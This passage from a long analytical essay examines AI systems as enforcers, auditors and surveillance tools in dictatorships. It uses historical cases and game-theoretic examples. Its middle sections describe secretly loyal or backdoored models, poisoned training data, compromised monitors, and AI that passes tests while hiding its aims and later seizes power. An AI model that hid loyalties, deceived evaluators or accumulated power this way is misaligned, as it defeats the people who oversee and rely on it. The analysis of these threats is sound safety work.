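A ruler who wanted to get rid of the enforcer could ask any of these people to stop it. Anyone who wanted to rule through it would have to change its behaviour without the others noticing, and its developers would be best placed to do that.

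The podestà's one-year term would be hard to copy. The factions could rotate the engineers who maintain the system, but a new team would need months to learn how it worked and would depend on the old team to teach them. The factions could also replace the AI model every year, but the same developer would probably supply the next one. Few companies can build an advanced AI model, whereas many Italians knew how to command soldiers and judge lawsuits. Repairs also cannot wait until the end of a term, and every update may change how the enforcer behaves, so the factions would have to approve each updated version as if it were a new enforcer.

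A maintainer with no ties to local factions is easier to find abroad. But its own government may still influence a foreign company, much as Genoa's first podestà, an outsider hired to govern the city, was tied to an emperor. Genoa could refuse the emperor's next choice because it could recruit from other cities and was willing to fight. A country whose army ran on one foreign company's software would find it much harder to refuse the demands of that company's government.

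Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* supports a quite different way of choosing guards. It finds that regimes founded in rebellion tend to last, and attributes this to deals between leaders and commanders who learned to trust each other during years of fighting together. The factions have no such history with an AI company, so they would have to rely on the podestà's kind of restraint.

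The factions could forbid the engineers to marry into their families or go into business with them. Genoa had similar rules because, as Greif explains, a clan that could not credibly promise the podestà a reward might still bind itself to him through a marriage or a joint venture. But the Genoese could see the podestà dining at a clan's house. An engineer can meet members of a faction remotely and be paid secretly abroad, which is harder to detect than a marriage.

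Audits would carry over better. The factions could keep every version of the software and every record of its decisions, and study them for far longer than fifteen days. A fine would not deter a computer program, so the vendor would have to pay it. A vendor with no assets in the country could ignore the fine unless it had left a deposit. The factions could also make the vendor's fee conditional on no faction having seized power, as Genoa did with the podestà. But control of a whole country might be worth more to the vendor, or to its government, than any fee the factions could afford.

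The podestà's most important restraint was his limited strength, and the factions could copy it by giving the enforcer only a small force. They would then have to keep armies of their own. In the Genoese example, a clan with 10 units would win about 80 per cent of its attacks on a family without soldiers, even if the podestà defended the family with his 4 units. So an enforcer modelled on the podestà would protect the general much better than it would protect the minister, who has no troops.

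An AI system's strength is also harder to measure than the number of soldiers a podestà had. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a future AI system highly skilled at hacking might take control of the army's existing robots and autonomous weapons. It adds that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. An enforcer with 4 units of its own might therefore acquire another 10 during a crisis.

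### Loyalties planted during training

Replacing the model every year would not remove a secret loyalty if each model helped to build the next. Forethought imagines the head of an AI company who has replaced his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successor, without any other person needing to know. Eventually the army buys one of these systems, which passes the army's tests and later carries out a coup.

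This would require AI far more capable than the systems that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. But the report notes that researchers had already made "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into models with freely available weights, and that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss them. It also cites a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this behavior alone doesn't prove that anyone planted it on purpose.

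Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, classifies secret loyalties by when the model acts on them and what it does. The timing ranges from a response to a single planted trigger to the model's own discretion, and the action ranges from one chosen in advance to any that the model assesses as useful.

A loyalty towards the far end of both scales could be almost impossible to detect in an AI judge. Suppose that over ten years the enforcer hears ten disputes, each so close that a fair judge would be equally likely to favour either side, and it rules for the ruler in eight. A fair judge would rule for him eight or more times in about 5 per cent of such decades. The other factions would be suspicious, but they couldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the enforcer.

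Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from January 2026, lists several actors who could plant a loyalty: a foreign power with skilled hackers, an employee of the AI company and an AI system with harmful aims of its own. Data poisoning means slipping examples into a model's training data so that it learns something its developers did not intend. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, preventing secret loyalties means making sure nobody can secretly edit the weights, the training data or the computers used for training. The factions would therefore have to guard the system for months before it reached their data centre, possibly while it was still at a company in another country.

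Besides audits, *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers let several independent groups attack a model to find its faults. Developers should protect their systems even against their own senior executives, and should train research AI systems to refuse to plant loyalties. Governments should buy military AI from several providers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

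Forethought wrote these recommendations for democracies. It grants that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but says one person cannot remove all of them, and gives government oversight as an example. In a dictatorship, the ruler usually controls government oversight, so the factions would have to provide their own inspectors, who would need protection from him.

They might instead use a second AI system to monitor the enforcer. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* accepts that good monitoring could restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. But it also warns that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitor, in which case two of the guards in Hurwicz's circle would serve the same attacker.

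### What if the system itself holds the power?

An AI enforcer might not serve its maintainers at all, because its developers could unknowingly fail to give it the aims they intended. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers plotters who use AI systems that only pretend to share their goals. The plotters might win and rule for a time before the systems took power for themselves. An enforcer with the same fault could behave perfectly while the factions were testing it and could still remove it, then change its behaviour once they had given it control of the army.

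An enforcer could also come to rule without having a hidden aim and without anyone planning it. To stop the ruler from building a second guard force, it might need to approve army recruitment, then large weapons purchases, then the taxes that could pay for them. Each new power could be a reasonable way to protect the bargain, but after ten years the ruler might be unable to appoint a colonel without the system's consent.

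The Bank of San Giorgio in Genoa was a human custodian that gained power gradually in this way. After Venice defeated Genoa in 1381, the city could not repay its creditors and gave them control of various taxes. According to Greif, the creditors formed the bank, which came to govern most of the towns under Genoese rule. Niccolò Machiavelli wrote that anyone who took power in Genoa had to respect the bank's rights, "as it possesses arms, money, and influence". The bank protected its members' property through decades of civil war, so a custodian that becomes powerful does not necessarily betray the people it serves. But the creditors ran the bank themselves, while the factions could not be sure of controlling an enforcer whose reasoning they did not understand.

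The factions could limit the danger from a faulty enforcer by making it depend on people for power, repairs and permission to act, but this would give those people more influence over it. They could reduce the maintainers' influence by letting the system repair itself, generate its own electricity and keep copies abroad, but then it would be harder to stop if it went wrong. No design removes both dangers, because anyone able to stop a faulty enforcer could also use that power when it was working properly.

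### Would it help to divide the work?

The obvious safeguard is to give no single maintainer enough power to misuse the system. One faction could run the data centre, another could check updates and a third could hold the encryption keys, so that each would depend on the others. Hurwicz offers some support for this by describing senior officials who advanced their careers by trapping bribe-takers. Likewise, the other factions might reward an engineer who exposed one faction's tampering.

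Splitting the work also makes conspiracy harder, for the same reason that the podestà stayed honest. If the ruler promises to make two maintainers ministers for helping him destroy the enforcer, they can foresee that nothing will force him to keep his promise once it is gone. He could reward them in advance, but then they might take the reward and do nothing. A marriage or a shared business might give both sides enough trust in each other to go ahead, so the Genoese bans on such ties would still be useful.

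The protection that the split provides depends on how many maintainers must agree. Suppose there are three maintainers, and the ruler has a 20 per cent chance of bribing each one, independently of the others. If any two can change the enforcer, he has about a 10 per cent chance of gaining control. If all three must agree, his chance falls below 1 per cent. But a ruler who wants the enforcer to stop working would much prefer the unanimous rule, because he then needs only one maintainer to block a repair, and he has a 49 per cent chance of bribing at least one.

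In practice the bribes would not be independent, because whatever frightened one maintainer would probably frighten the others. If the ruler arrested one engineer's family, for example, the other engineers might comply without further arrests.

Deadlock can also happen without a bribe. Under Genoa's consuls, each clan supported only those city projects that would not strengthen its rival, so for half a century Genoa gained fewer trading privileges than it could have. Factions would judge updates to the enforcer the same way. The faction with the most troops to hide would oppose an update that let the enforcer track troop movements more accurately. The ruler could wait while the system's defenses gradually fell behind new attacks.

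An emergency rule could let any one maintainer restore the last version they had all approved, but not install a new one. This would quickly undo a harmful update, but it would not help if the approved version contained the fault.

The factions can divide the authority to approve an update more easily than the knowledge needed to judge it. If one company writes every update and the three signers cannot tell what it does, they will sign whatever the company gives them, and the company will be the real maintainer. Each faction could instead hire a different developer, with the enforcer allowed to act only when most of the developers' models agreed. A plotter would then have to corrupt several companies, though poisoned data that all of them used might still affect every model.

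Using separate developers would also give each faction its own AI system, much as each Genoese clan kept its own soldiers. A company that controlled only one of the three models could not rule the country through it, and would also have to contend with the troops that the factions had kept. The general could accept this arrangement because he would still have his troops if the other two models turned against him. The minister has no soldiers and would still have to hope that the other models did not turn.

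## Would AI monitoring of the ruler make his promises believable?

An AI system that only watches the ruler and reports to his supporters is less dangerous than one that commands the army, because corrupting it gives no one any weapons. The supporters would keep whatever troops they have and decide how to respond to its reports. It would help most if supporters fail to hold a ruler to his word because they cannot see what he is doing, and least if they are too weak to do so.

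### Empty payouts and needless revolts

In the 2009 version of Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler promises his allies a share of the gains from governing. A good year brings in money, a crisis year brings in nothing, and only the ruler sees the accounts. Allies who receive nothing cannot tell whether the treasury is empty or the ruler has kept their share. They can punish him only by rebelling, and if they never rebelled when he didn't pay, he would claim a crisis every year. They therefore have to threaten rebellion whenever he fails to pay, even though he will sometimes be telling the truth.

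Suppose a good year brings in 100, of which the allies should get 40, and one year in five is a crisis. Suppose also that half of all rebellions succeed. This is close to the record for coups in dictatorships between 1950 and 2014, for which Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* reports 236 successful and 235 failed attempts. An honest ruler then has a 10 per cent chance of losing power every year, because his allies cannot verify crises and so rebel when one happens.

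If the allies can see the accounts, they have no reason to rebel in a genuine crisis. An honest ruler can then expect to stay longer, so he has more to lose by cheating. By Boix and Svolik's formulas, the ruler in the example keeps his promise under secret accounts only if he values next year's income at least 67 per cent as much as this year's. Open accounts lower that threshold to 62.5 per cent. They therefore make only slightly more rulers trustworthy in this example, and the larger benefit is that they prevent needless revolts.

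Boix and Svolik suggest that a council could review the government's revenue and spending regularly, or that the ruler could consult his allies on major policies. An honest ruler would gain from this too. But monitoring works only while the ruler needs allies, which he does only while his own share of the country's power is below the threshold for ruling alone. As he approaches that threshold, rebellions become less likely to succeed. If the chance of success in the example fell from 50 to 40 per cent and nothing else changed, a ruler who valued next year's income at 65 per cent of this year's would start to cheat even with open accounts. Beyond the threshold, open accounts would show his former allies their losses but would not restrain him.

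### Do councils and parties have this effect?

In their 2013 article, Boix and Svolik conclude from historical cases and data on many countries that such institutions do help dictatorships survive. The working version describes two statistical tests. One test follows dictatorships over time to see when they have legislatures. Because the balance of power can't be measured directly, the test uses two proxies for it. The first is how far a country depends on a few exports, which presumably strengthens the ruler because he can collect the income from, say, an oilfield without much help. The second is the end of the Cold War, which presumably weakened rulers who had relied on foreign patrons. Both were related to the existence of legislatures in the direction the model predicts. However, the end of the Cold War changed much else, including what foreign donors demanded, so its link to legislatures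 is weak evidence about the balance of power.

The other test compares how long leaders stayed in office. Leaders with such institutions lasted longer, and economic downturns endangered them less. The downturn result fits the model especially well, because allies who cannot see the accounts would suspect theft in a bad year. But rulers who were already secure may have been more willing to create legislatures. Parties also hand out jobs, which gives members a reason to defend the regime whether or not they can see the accounts.

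In Boix and Svolik's Mexican case, the country had over 50 presidents in the first four decades after independence in 1821, about one every nine months. Benito Juárez and Porfirio Díaz later governed through force and fraudulent elections. In 1929 President Plutarco Elías Calles founded the party later known as the PRI. It held power until 2000, and under its rules each president served a single six-year term and chose his successor. The case provides little evidence about auditing, though, because politicians could easily check the most important promise, that the president would leave after six years, without an audit.

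The Soviet Politburo did something closer to what an AI monitor would have to do. Its regular meetings gave Khrushchev's colleagues enough warning to move against him in 1957, but did not guarantee that they would win.

A later study, Kim and Sudduth's *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, narrows the claim. It covers 118 authoritarian countries from 1946 to 2010 and separates two kinds of coup. In a reshuffling coup, members of the ruling coalition replace the leader but keep the regime, as Argentina's juntas did in the early 1970s. A regime-changing coup removes the whole ruling group, as when Libyan officers ended the monarchy in 1969. Parties and legislatures were associated with fewer attempts at reshuffling coups but had no significant association with attempts at regime-changing ones, which accounted for 193 of the 310 attempts.

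Kim and Sudduth explain that people outside the ruling coalition want to replace the insiders, so they do not want the ruler to keep his bargain with them. An AI auditor that proved to every minister that he was receiving his full share would not calm a colonel who had no share.

### What an audit would add

Suppose a ruler's allies think there is a 10 per cent chance that he will keep their share this year whatever the treasury holds. If he is honest, there is a 20 per cent chance that a bad year will leave him nothing to pay them. In 1,000 such years, he would steal their share in 100 and be honest but unable to pay in 180. If the allies receive nothing, they should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that he has cheated from 10 to 36 per cent.

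The allies now get an auditor that is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the ruler has stolen the money.

| What the allies know after an empty payout | Years in which he stole | Honest bad years | Chance that he cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that he did not pay | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| The auditor reports theft | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| The auditor reports a bad year | 5 | 171 | 3% |

If the allies rebelled after every empty payout, 180 of their 280 rebellions would be against an honest ruler. If they rebelled only when the auditor reported theft, 9 of their 104 rebellions would be against an honest ruler, but they would miss 5 of the 100 thefts.

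An audit is most valuable for promises like this one, where the victim can see that he has not received what he was promised but not why. A general who has lost his ministry, for example, might want an auditor to tell the other allies whether the ruler's stated reason, such as treason, was true. The auditor could thus give the members of Myerson's court the facts they need to judge whether the ruler had broken his word.

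### What could an AI auditor read?

Human auditors examine samples because they cannot read everything. An AI system could compare every line of the budget with treasury payments, and every appointment decree with the posts the ruler had promised. It could read military orders to see whether battalions were moving out of the general's command a few at a time. With access to the ruler's messages, it might find him telling one faction that the oil money had run out while offering the same money to another.

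Most of these records contain secrets that the state has good reason to protect, so the auditor would need to read a great deal and report very little. The parties could agree on a short list of questions, such as whether the ruler paid faction B its share of last year's revenue, and let the auditor answer only "kept", "broken" or "cannot tell". Secure hardware of the kind Schlegel and Sun study could then delete the files.

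Even answers this short can reveal secrets if the allies choose the questions. Suppose a general may ask whether the palace guard has more men than any number he names. If the guard has at most a thousand men, he could find its exact size with about ten questions by starting at 500 and halving the range after each answer. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the questions and the dates of the reports in advance, but that would also make it easier for the ruler to arrange his affairs around them.

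An AI auditor may report that it cannot tell whether the ruler has kept his promise. If that report has no consequences, a ruler who has stolen oil revenue will withhold the records that would show it. If his allies treat the report as a breach, he may have to show the auditor the names of his spies to prove that he has kept his word about the revenue. A workable agreement would probably list the records he must always produce and treat any missing record as a breach.

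### A ruler who writes the records

The calculation uses 95 per cent on the assumption that the ruler cannot choose what the auditor sees, but he usually can, because he controls the treasury, the ministries and the telephone exchange.

If the ruler can disguise half of his thefts, a report of a bad year will no longer be very reassuring. The auditor will miss 50 thefts and correctly report 171 honest bad years, so the chance that he stole despite such a report will be 23 per cent instead of 3. If he can disguise every theft so well that the auditor accuses him no more often when he steals than when he is honest, the chance of theft will be 36 per cent whatever the auditor reports. Allies who still believed the original 3 per cent would be worse off than with no auditor, because they would stop being suspicious.

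Records that the ruler does not write offer some protection. The buyers of the country's oil know what they paid for it, and each faction knows what it received. An AI auditor could also estimate exports from satellite pictures of tankers and compare the estimate with the official accounts. Because large flows of money are hard to hide from every outsider, a promise to share oil revenue is much harder to break in secret than a promise not to undermine the general.

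The ruler can also keep the records accurate but make decisions elsewhere. Stalin did this in unrecorded late-night meetings. Boix and Svolik write that only four to eight others took part, and that nobody was formally elected to the group or expelled from it. An AI system with access to every Politburo document would have found that the Politburo had correct rules but little to decide.

A ruler could evade the monitor by giving orders aloud on a walk in the garden, or by routing a contract through his brother-in-law's company. The monitor might still detect that the army had moved without a written order, or that the official cabinet had stopped discussing the army. The allies would then know that he was making decisions out of sight, but not what he had decided. They could agree that soldiers must ignore any order missing from the register, but this would protect them only if soldiers still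 obeyed the rule when the ruler gave them an order in person.

### Warnings and coups

Allies would most like to know about a breach before it happens. An AI system that reads appointments and orders might detect that the ruler was replacing the officers around a general or building up a new guard, and warn the general while he still commanded his troops. But such a warning is much less reliable than the annual audit, because purges are rare.

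Suppose the ruler is preparing a purge in one month out of every hundred, and the system is again right 95 per cent of the time. In 1,000 months it would detect about 10 purges and raise about 50 false alarms. Only 16 per cent of its warnings would be true, compared with 91 per cent for the equally accurate auditor. The audit does better because the allies consult it only after an empty payout, when they already have reason to be suspicious. If the allies overthrew the ruler at every warning, they would bring back the needless revolts that monitoring was supposed to prevent.

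A shared warning also helps allies who want power for themselves. Each is more likely to rebel if he expects the others to, and a warning that reaches all of them at once could create that expectation. An ambitious general might wait for the next warning and, knowing that the others had received it too, rebel without caring whether it was true.

The allies could require a second investigation before anyone acted. This would reduce false alarms but give a guilty ruler time to finish the purge. A private warning to the threatened general would be harder to exploit for a joint coup, but it would also make it harder for the general to organise a joint defence.

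### Why do some autocrats publish their figures?

A ruler could let the auditor publish its findings to the whole country, which would make them hard to suppress. But *Why Do Autocrats Disclose?* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2019) gives a reason to expect that the more people knew about a breach, the less firmly he would be bound.

One argument is that a ruler can deter his inner circle from moving against him by making the public better informed. Mass protest threatens both. Citizens rarely protest unless they expect many others to join them, and published economic statistics let each citizen know what the others know about the government's performance. Disclosure therefore makes mass protest easier, and a coup makes it more likely still because it shows that the regime is divided. Members of the elite who move against their leader may lose their own positions if protests follow.

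Suppose the ruler takes 60 per cent of the regime's income and the elite take 40. If the elite replace him, they get 60 instead of 40, but a coup doubles the chance that a popular revolt overthrows the whole regime. If that chance is 5 per cent without a coup, loyalty is worth 38 to the elite and a coup is worth 54, so they remove him. If it is 25 per cent, both are worth 30, and they have no reason to remove him. The ruler therefore prefers to disclose enough to raise the chance of a revolt to 25 per cent, even though a revolt would overthrow him too.

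If a coup would multiply the danger by four instead of two, 10 per cent would be enough to deter the elite. Hollyer and colleagues represent an entrenched leader this way, since his removal would be more likely to bring down the whole regime. They therefore expect new leaders to disclose more than entrenched ones, and personal dictators to disclose less than leaders of regimes with established institutions.

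The manuscript version, *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018), uses an index that scores governments' openness by which of 240 World Bank statistics they reported between 1980 and 2010. The World Bank is likely to drop figures it does not believe, so an obvious lie counts as a missing figure. An AI auditor could also count doubtful records as missing.

An increase in openness of one standard deviation (a measure of how much countries typically differ) was associated with a 35 to 40 per cent lower risk of a coup. For one set of estimates, the uncertainty range for this reduction was 3 to 58 per cent. A new leader's risk of losing office to a coup in his first year was about 3.25 per cent in a very secretive dictatorship and 1.75 per cent in a very open one. In earlier work, the same three political scientists found that the same increase in openness was associated with a 38 to 61 per cent higher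 risk of a transition to democracy.

These estimates rest on few cases, with 36 coups among 89 leaders in one set, and they cannot prove that disclosure caused the difference. A government that collects good statistics may also be better at preventing coups. The analysis controls for income per person and earlier coups, but these are only rough measures of how capable a state is.

Boix and Svolik also connect transparency with fewer coups, but for a different reason. In their account, members of the coalition can see what the ruler is doing, so he cheats less and they have less cause to rebel. Hollyer and colleagues argue that the coalition is afraid to rebel, even when it has cause, because citizens can see how the country is doing, and that this leaves the ruler freer to ignore his allies.

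The audience for an AI audit therefore matters as much as its accuracy. A confidential report to the factions could help them punish a breach. If the auditor published the accounts, citizens would learn how much the ruler and the factions had been taking, and the factions might decide that an open quarrel with him was too dangerous. Publishing only a finding that he had cheated one general would probably stir the public less. A ruler might therefore offer to publish everything to protect himself from the factions, not to help them hold him to his promises.

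### When the allies know and cannot act

Guinea under its first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, had most of the institutions through which allies might watch a ruler. According to Meng, its National Assembly met twice a year and elections took place regularly. But the assembly's only formal function was to endorse the laws and budget requests he sent it. He abolished the posts of prime minister and defence minister for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. No other politician held office securely enough to build a following. When he died in 1984, soldiers seized power, dissolved the assembly and disbanded the party.

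Tanzania had a similar ruling party and assembly, but its presidents regularly filled the main cabinet posts and seldom changed their vice-presidents, so each vice-president was the obvious successor. The constitution gained term limits and succession rules under the first president, Julius Nyerere. The regime survived his departure in 1985 and later changes of president. The two cases illustrate Meng's argument about offices that carry real power, but they are a weak test of it because the countries differ in many other ways.

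An AI auditor could have given Guinea's deputies far more information than the budget requests did, including how the president spent the money and which minister he meant to dismiss next. But it would not have given them troops, money of their own or posts that he could not abolish. The allies could connect the auditor to an escrow account that paid the victim if the auditor found theft, but then the escrow, not the auditor, would bind the ruler, and only to the extent that he could not interfere with it.

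Monitoring does not bind a ruler unless someone can punish him for what it reveals. A general who learns that the ruler has cheated him can march on the palace, and a ruler who expects this may decide to pay what he promised. A minister without soldiers can only take the evidence to people who command them, and hope they conclude that the ruler could cheat them too.

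## Does AI monitoring of supporters secure a ruler or mislead him?

A ruler can also use AI to watch his supporters. He wants to know which generals are loyal and which are waiting for a better offer. He cannot find out by asking them, because both kinds will say they are loyal.

### The dictator's dilemma

In late 1989, four days before he was executed, Romania's communist ruler Nicolae Ceauşescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled. Tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square in 1968, but this time the crowd jeered, and film of the speech shows his shock.

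*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues 2024) uses his fall to illustrate the dictator's dilemma, an idea that Ronald Wintrobe named in his work on the political economy of dictatorship. The more people fear a ruler, the less they will risk displeasing him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for professing views in public that one does not hold in private, as these frightened people do.

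The police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt, so repression does not always make a ruler easier to overthrow. Gehlbach and colleagues weigh the two effects in a model. Suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular. If he is popular, he always sees signs of support, and if he is not, fear sometimes produces the same signs. His opponents will rise against him unless they are at least 70 per cent sure that he is popular.

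Under mild repression, an unpopular ruler might see false signs of support 20 per cent of the time. When support is visible, there is then a 77 per cent chance that he is popular, so his opponents stay at home. If harsher repression raises the rate of false signs to 60 per cent, that chance falls to 53 per cent, and his opponents will rise up. He can call out his forces and survive, but if doing so would lose him more than 47 per cent of the value of his office, he will do better to gamble that the support is real. Ceauşescu lost a gamble of this kind. Under very harsh repression, the ruler learns almost nothing from signs of support, but his forces are already on the payroll, so he calls them out whether or not anyone is plotting.

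The model is about a ruler and the public. A ruler who doubts his own generals is worse off, because they command the forces he would call out.

Some authoritarian governments try to get around the dilemma by running opinion polls that only officials may read, or by setting up petition systems. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that these governments want to know what people think without letting the public find out. But a general considering a coup would be very unlikely to tell a pollster.

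### Watching behaviour instead of asking for opinions

AI might let a ruler assess his supporters' loyalty without asking them. A general who praises the ruler in every speech still carries a phone, spends money and meets other officers. Software could compare the general's habits with those of his colleagues and detect that he had begun to see two tank commanders he used to ignore. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance solves the ruler's problem of not knowing what individual citizens really feel about his regime. If this is right, the ruler can learn from what people do even when they are too afraid to tell him what they think.

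However, people also change their behavior when they know that software is watching them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Once the police rely on certain keywords, journeys or friendships to identify suspects, people learn to avoid them. They speak in code or leave their phones at home. A system trained on a past conspiracy, in which the plotters telephoned each other at night, would miss later plotters who knew to avoid such calls.

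Repression also limits what the software can learn, because a model needs examples of disloyalty to recognise it. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a 2025 conference paper, the political scientist Eddie Yang uses the term "authoritarian data problem" for the way training data contain less useful information as repression increases. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same difficulty in censorship, where users censor themselves and keep inventing puns and euphemisms. An earlier article that Yang co-wrote, *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, mentions that a repressive government can reduce the problem by training its systems with data from democracies, where people speak freely.

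That may work for political complaints, which people everywhere write down in huge numbers. Palace plots are much rarer. The record of coups that Meng uses contains 471 attempts in all the world's dictatorships over 65 years, and most of the plotters had no mobile phones. The people a ruler most needs to watch are also the best placed to evade detection. A security chief may know what the system records, or even be in charge of it.

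The records themselves may be false. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe local officials who hide trouble when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reasons to overstate how well it works. In 2022, depositors in the Chinese province of Henan wanted to protest because they could not get their money out of rural banks. Local officials reportedly turned their health codes red, which falsely marked them as covid risks and stopped them from travelling. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace go further and argue that AI can distort a dictator's decisions and make him more dangerous.

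### Zero Trust

Some records are hard to falsify because several offices hold a copy. China tried to use such records against corruption, with a system that its researchers called Zero Trust. Chen (2019) described the system in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, an article for the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post based mostly on interviews with people who worked on it.

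The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies had developed the system together. It could search more than 150 protected government databases and map each official's relatives and friends. It looked for unusual growth in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract by someone close to the official. It then calculated the chance that corruption explained these signs and alerted the authorities if it exceeded a set level. Officials sometimes invented data, but the system could compare several sources and use satellite images to check whether a village had got the road the government had paid for.

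According to Chen, Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. There is no matching count of honest officials who fell under suspicion or corrupt ones who escaped it. The system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions, so party inspectors checked each result.

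The system ran in only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote, which made up about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area. One researcher said the aim was to avoid provoking large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful officials. Even so, no officials in one county wanted to hand over their data, though they usually did under pressure. Others objected that no law gave a computer the right to read such files. By 2019, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county had all switched the system off, and the researchers saw little hope of extending it to the whole country.

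The party has not given up the method in the seven years since. In January 2025 and again in January 2026, its Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates members, called for more use of data and information technology. Yang Zekun (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, that discipline bodies are building big-data centres, platforms that supervise how officials use public power, and shared workspaces for handling cases. Investigators of Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, used data analysis to compare decades of his work records with project documents and personal connections. In August 2025 a court sentenced him to 14 years for bribery. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records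 that risk alerts from an AI system led to confirmed cases of bribery and bid rigging.

These accounts rest largely on what Chinese authorities chose to publish, and Yang Zekun's article does not mention Zero Trust, so they do not show whether the old system survived. But they suggest that resistance in a few counties did not stop party leaders in Beijing, who have more power over officials than a county inspector.

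### Ten plotters among a thousand officials

Plots are harder to detect than bribes, because a bribe usually leaves a trail of money and a plot may leave only a few conversations. Far fewer officials plot than take bribes, so most accusations of plotting would be false, just as most of the monitor's warnings of a purge would be.

Suppose that 10 of a ruler's 1,000 senior officials are plotting against him, and that a monitoring system correctly classifies 95 per cent of plotters and 95 per cent of loyal officials. It will flag 9 or 10 of the plotters and about 50 of the 990 loyal officials, so only 16 per cent of those flagged will be guilty. If 200 of the 1,000 took bribes, an equally accurate system would flag 190 of them and 40 honest officials, so 83 per cent of those flagged would be guilty.

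The ruler can set the threshold at which the system flags someone as a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma, because a lower threshold flags more innocent people and a higher one misses more real threats. The table shows the choice for the ruler's 1,000 officials, assuming that the system gives each official a suspicion score and that the scores of loyal officials and of plotters follow bell curves of the same width.

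| Threshold | Plotters flagged (of 10) | Loyal officials flagged (of 990) | Share of suspects who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 157 | 6% |
| Middle | 9 or 10 | 50 | 16% |
| High | 8 | 6 | 56% |

If the ruler uses the high threshold, he accuses few loyal officials but leaves two plotters free, one of whom may command the palace guard.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, a pattern they call threshold whiplash. Their main example is China's covid policy. For almost three years local officials enforced strict lockdowns. Protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government suddenly relaxed the rules, while the police pursued some of the protesters. The example fits only loosely, because the government was also under economic strain and much of the policy had nothing to do with AI. But a ruler who had just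 purged 50 loyal officials by mistake might well raise the threshold, and lower it again after the next coup attempt.

They also argue that better AI cannot remove the problem. This is convincing for a whole population but less so for a small group of officials. If a million people include 10 real threats, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time will still flag about 10,000 innocent people, far too many for the police to check. If 1,000 officials include 10 plotters, the same system would flag about 10 plotters and 10 loyal officials. Even the less accurate system, which is right 95 per cent of the time, would flag only about 59 officials, and investigators could look into them one by one. If the investigators used independent evidence and were also right 95 per cent of the time, they would end up with about 9 plotters and 2 or 3 loyal officials.

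False alarms are therefore a much smaller problem for a ruler who monitors his elite than for one who monitors his whole people. His bigger problem is that he cannot know whether the system is right 95 per cent of the time. He would need a list of real plotters to check its results against. If his interrogators force confessions from all 59 suspects, his records will show that every suspect was guilty, and the next version of the system will be trained on data that labels 50 innocent people as plotters.

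### What a purge does to the loyal

Suppose the ruler purges all 59 without waiting for an investigation. A loyal official who survives learns that loyalty doesn't guarantee his safety. If the ruler does this every year and the errors are independent, an official who never plots has a 40 per cent chance of losing his post within ten years.

A supporter whom the ruler might dismiss by mistake will want to be paid for that risk. In Myerson's island example, a captain needs a wage of 2.5 to make fighting worthwhile. If he also faces a 5 per cent risk each year that the ruler will dismiss him by mistake, the wage has to rise to 5 × (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.05) / 0.5 = 3. An army of 30 captains would then cost 90, the island's whole revenue, so the ruler could not afford the army that his supporters had been willing to provide before he began to test their loyalty.

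A plotter still runs a much greater risk than a loyal official, so the system may still deter people from plotting. But if the ruler purges every suspect, anyone who learns that the system has flagged him has nothing more to lose by rebelling, and 50 of the 59 suspects had no thought of rebelling before. The ruler therefore has to arrest them all at once and in secret, and the security officers he sends may have friends on the list.

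A purge also makes it harder for the survivors to tell whether the ruler is keeping his promises. In Myerson's court, a captain's absence can be a sign to the others that the ruler has cheated him. After the purge, it could also mean that he was plotting, that the AI system flagged him by mistake, or that the ruler wanted to give his post to a relative and added his name to the list. The ruler can now blame the system when he breaks a promise, and the Henan health codes suggest that officials will use a technical system as a pretext when it suits them.

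The survivors may protect themselves by doing less. MacroPolo (2022) found that fear was effective but unsustainable in Chinese leader Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, because officials took less initiative in case any misstep brought punishment. Officials who fear punishment are also unlikely to bring the ruler bad news.

### Advice from people who are afraid

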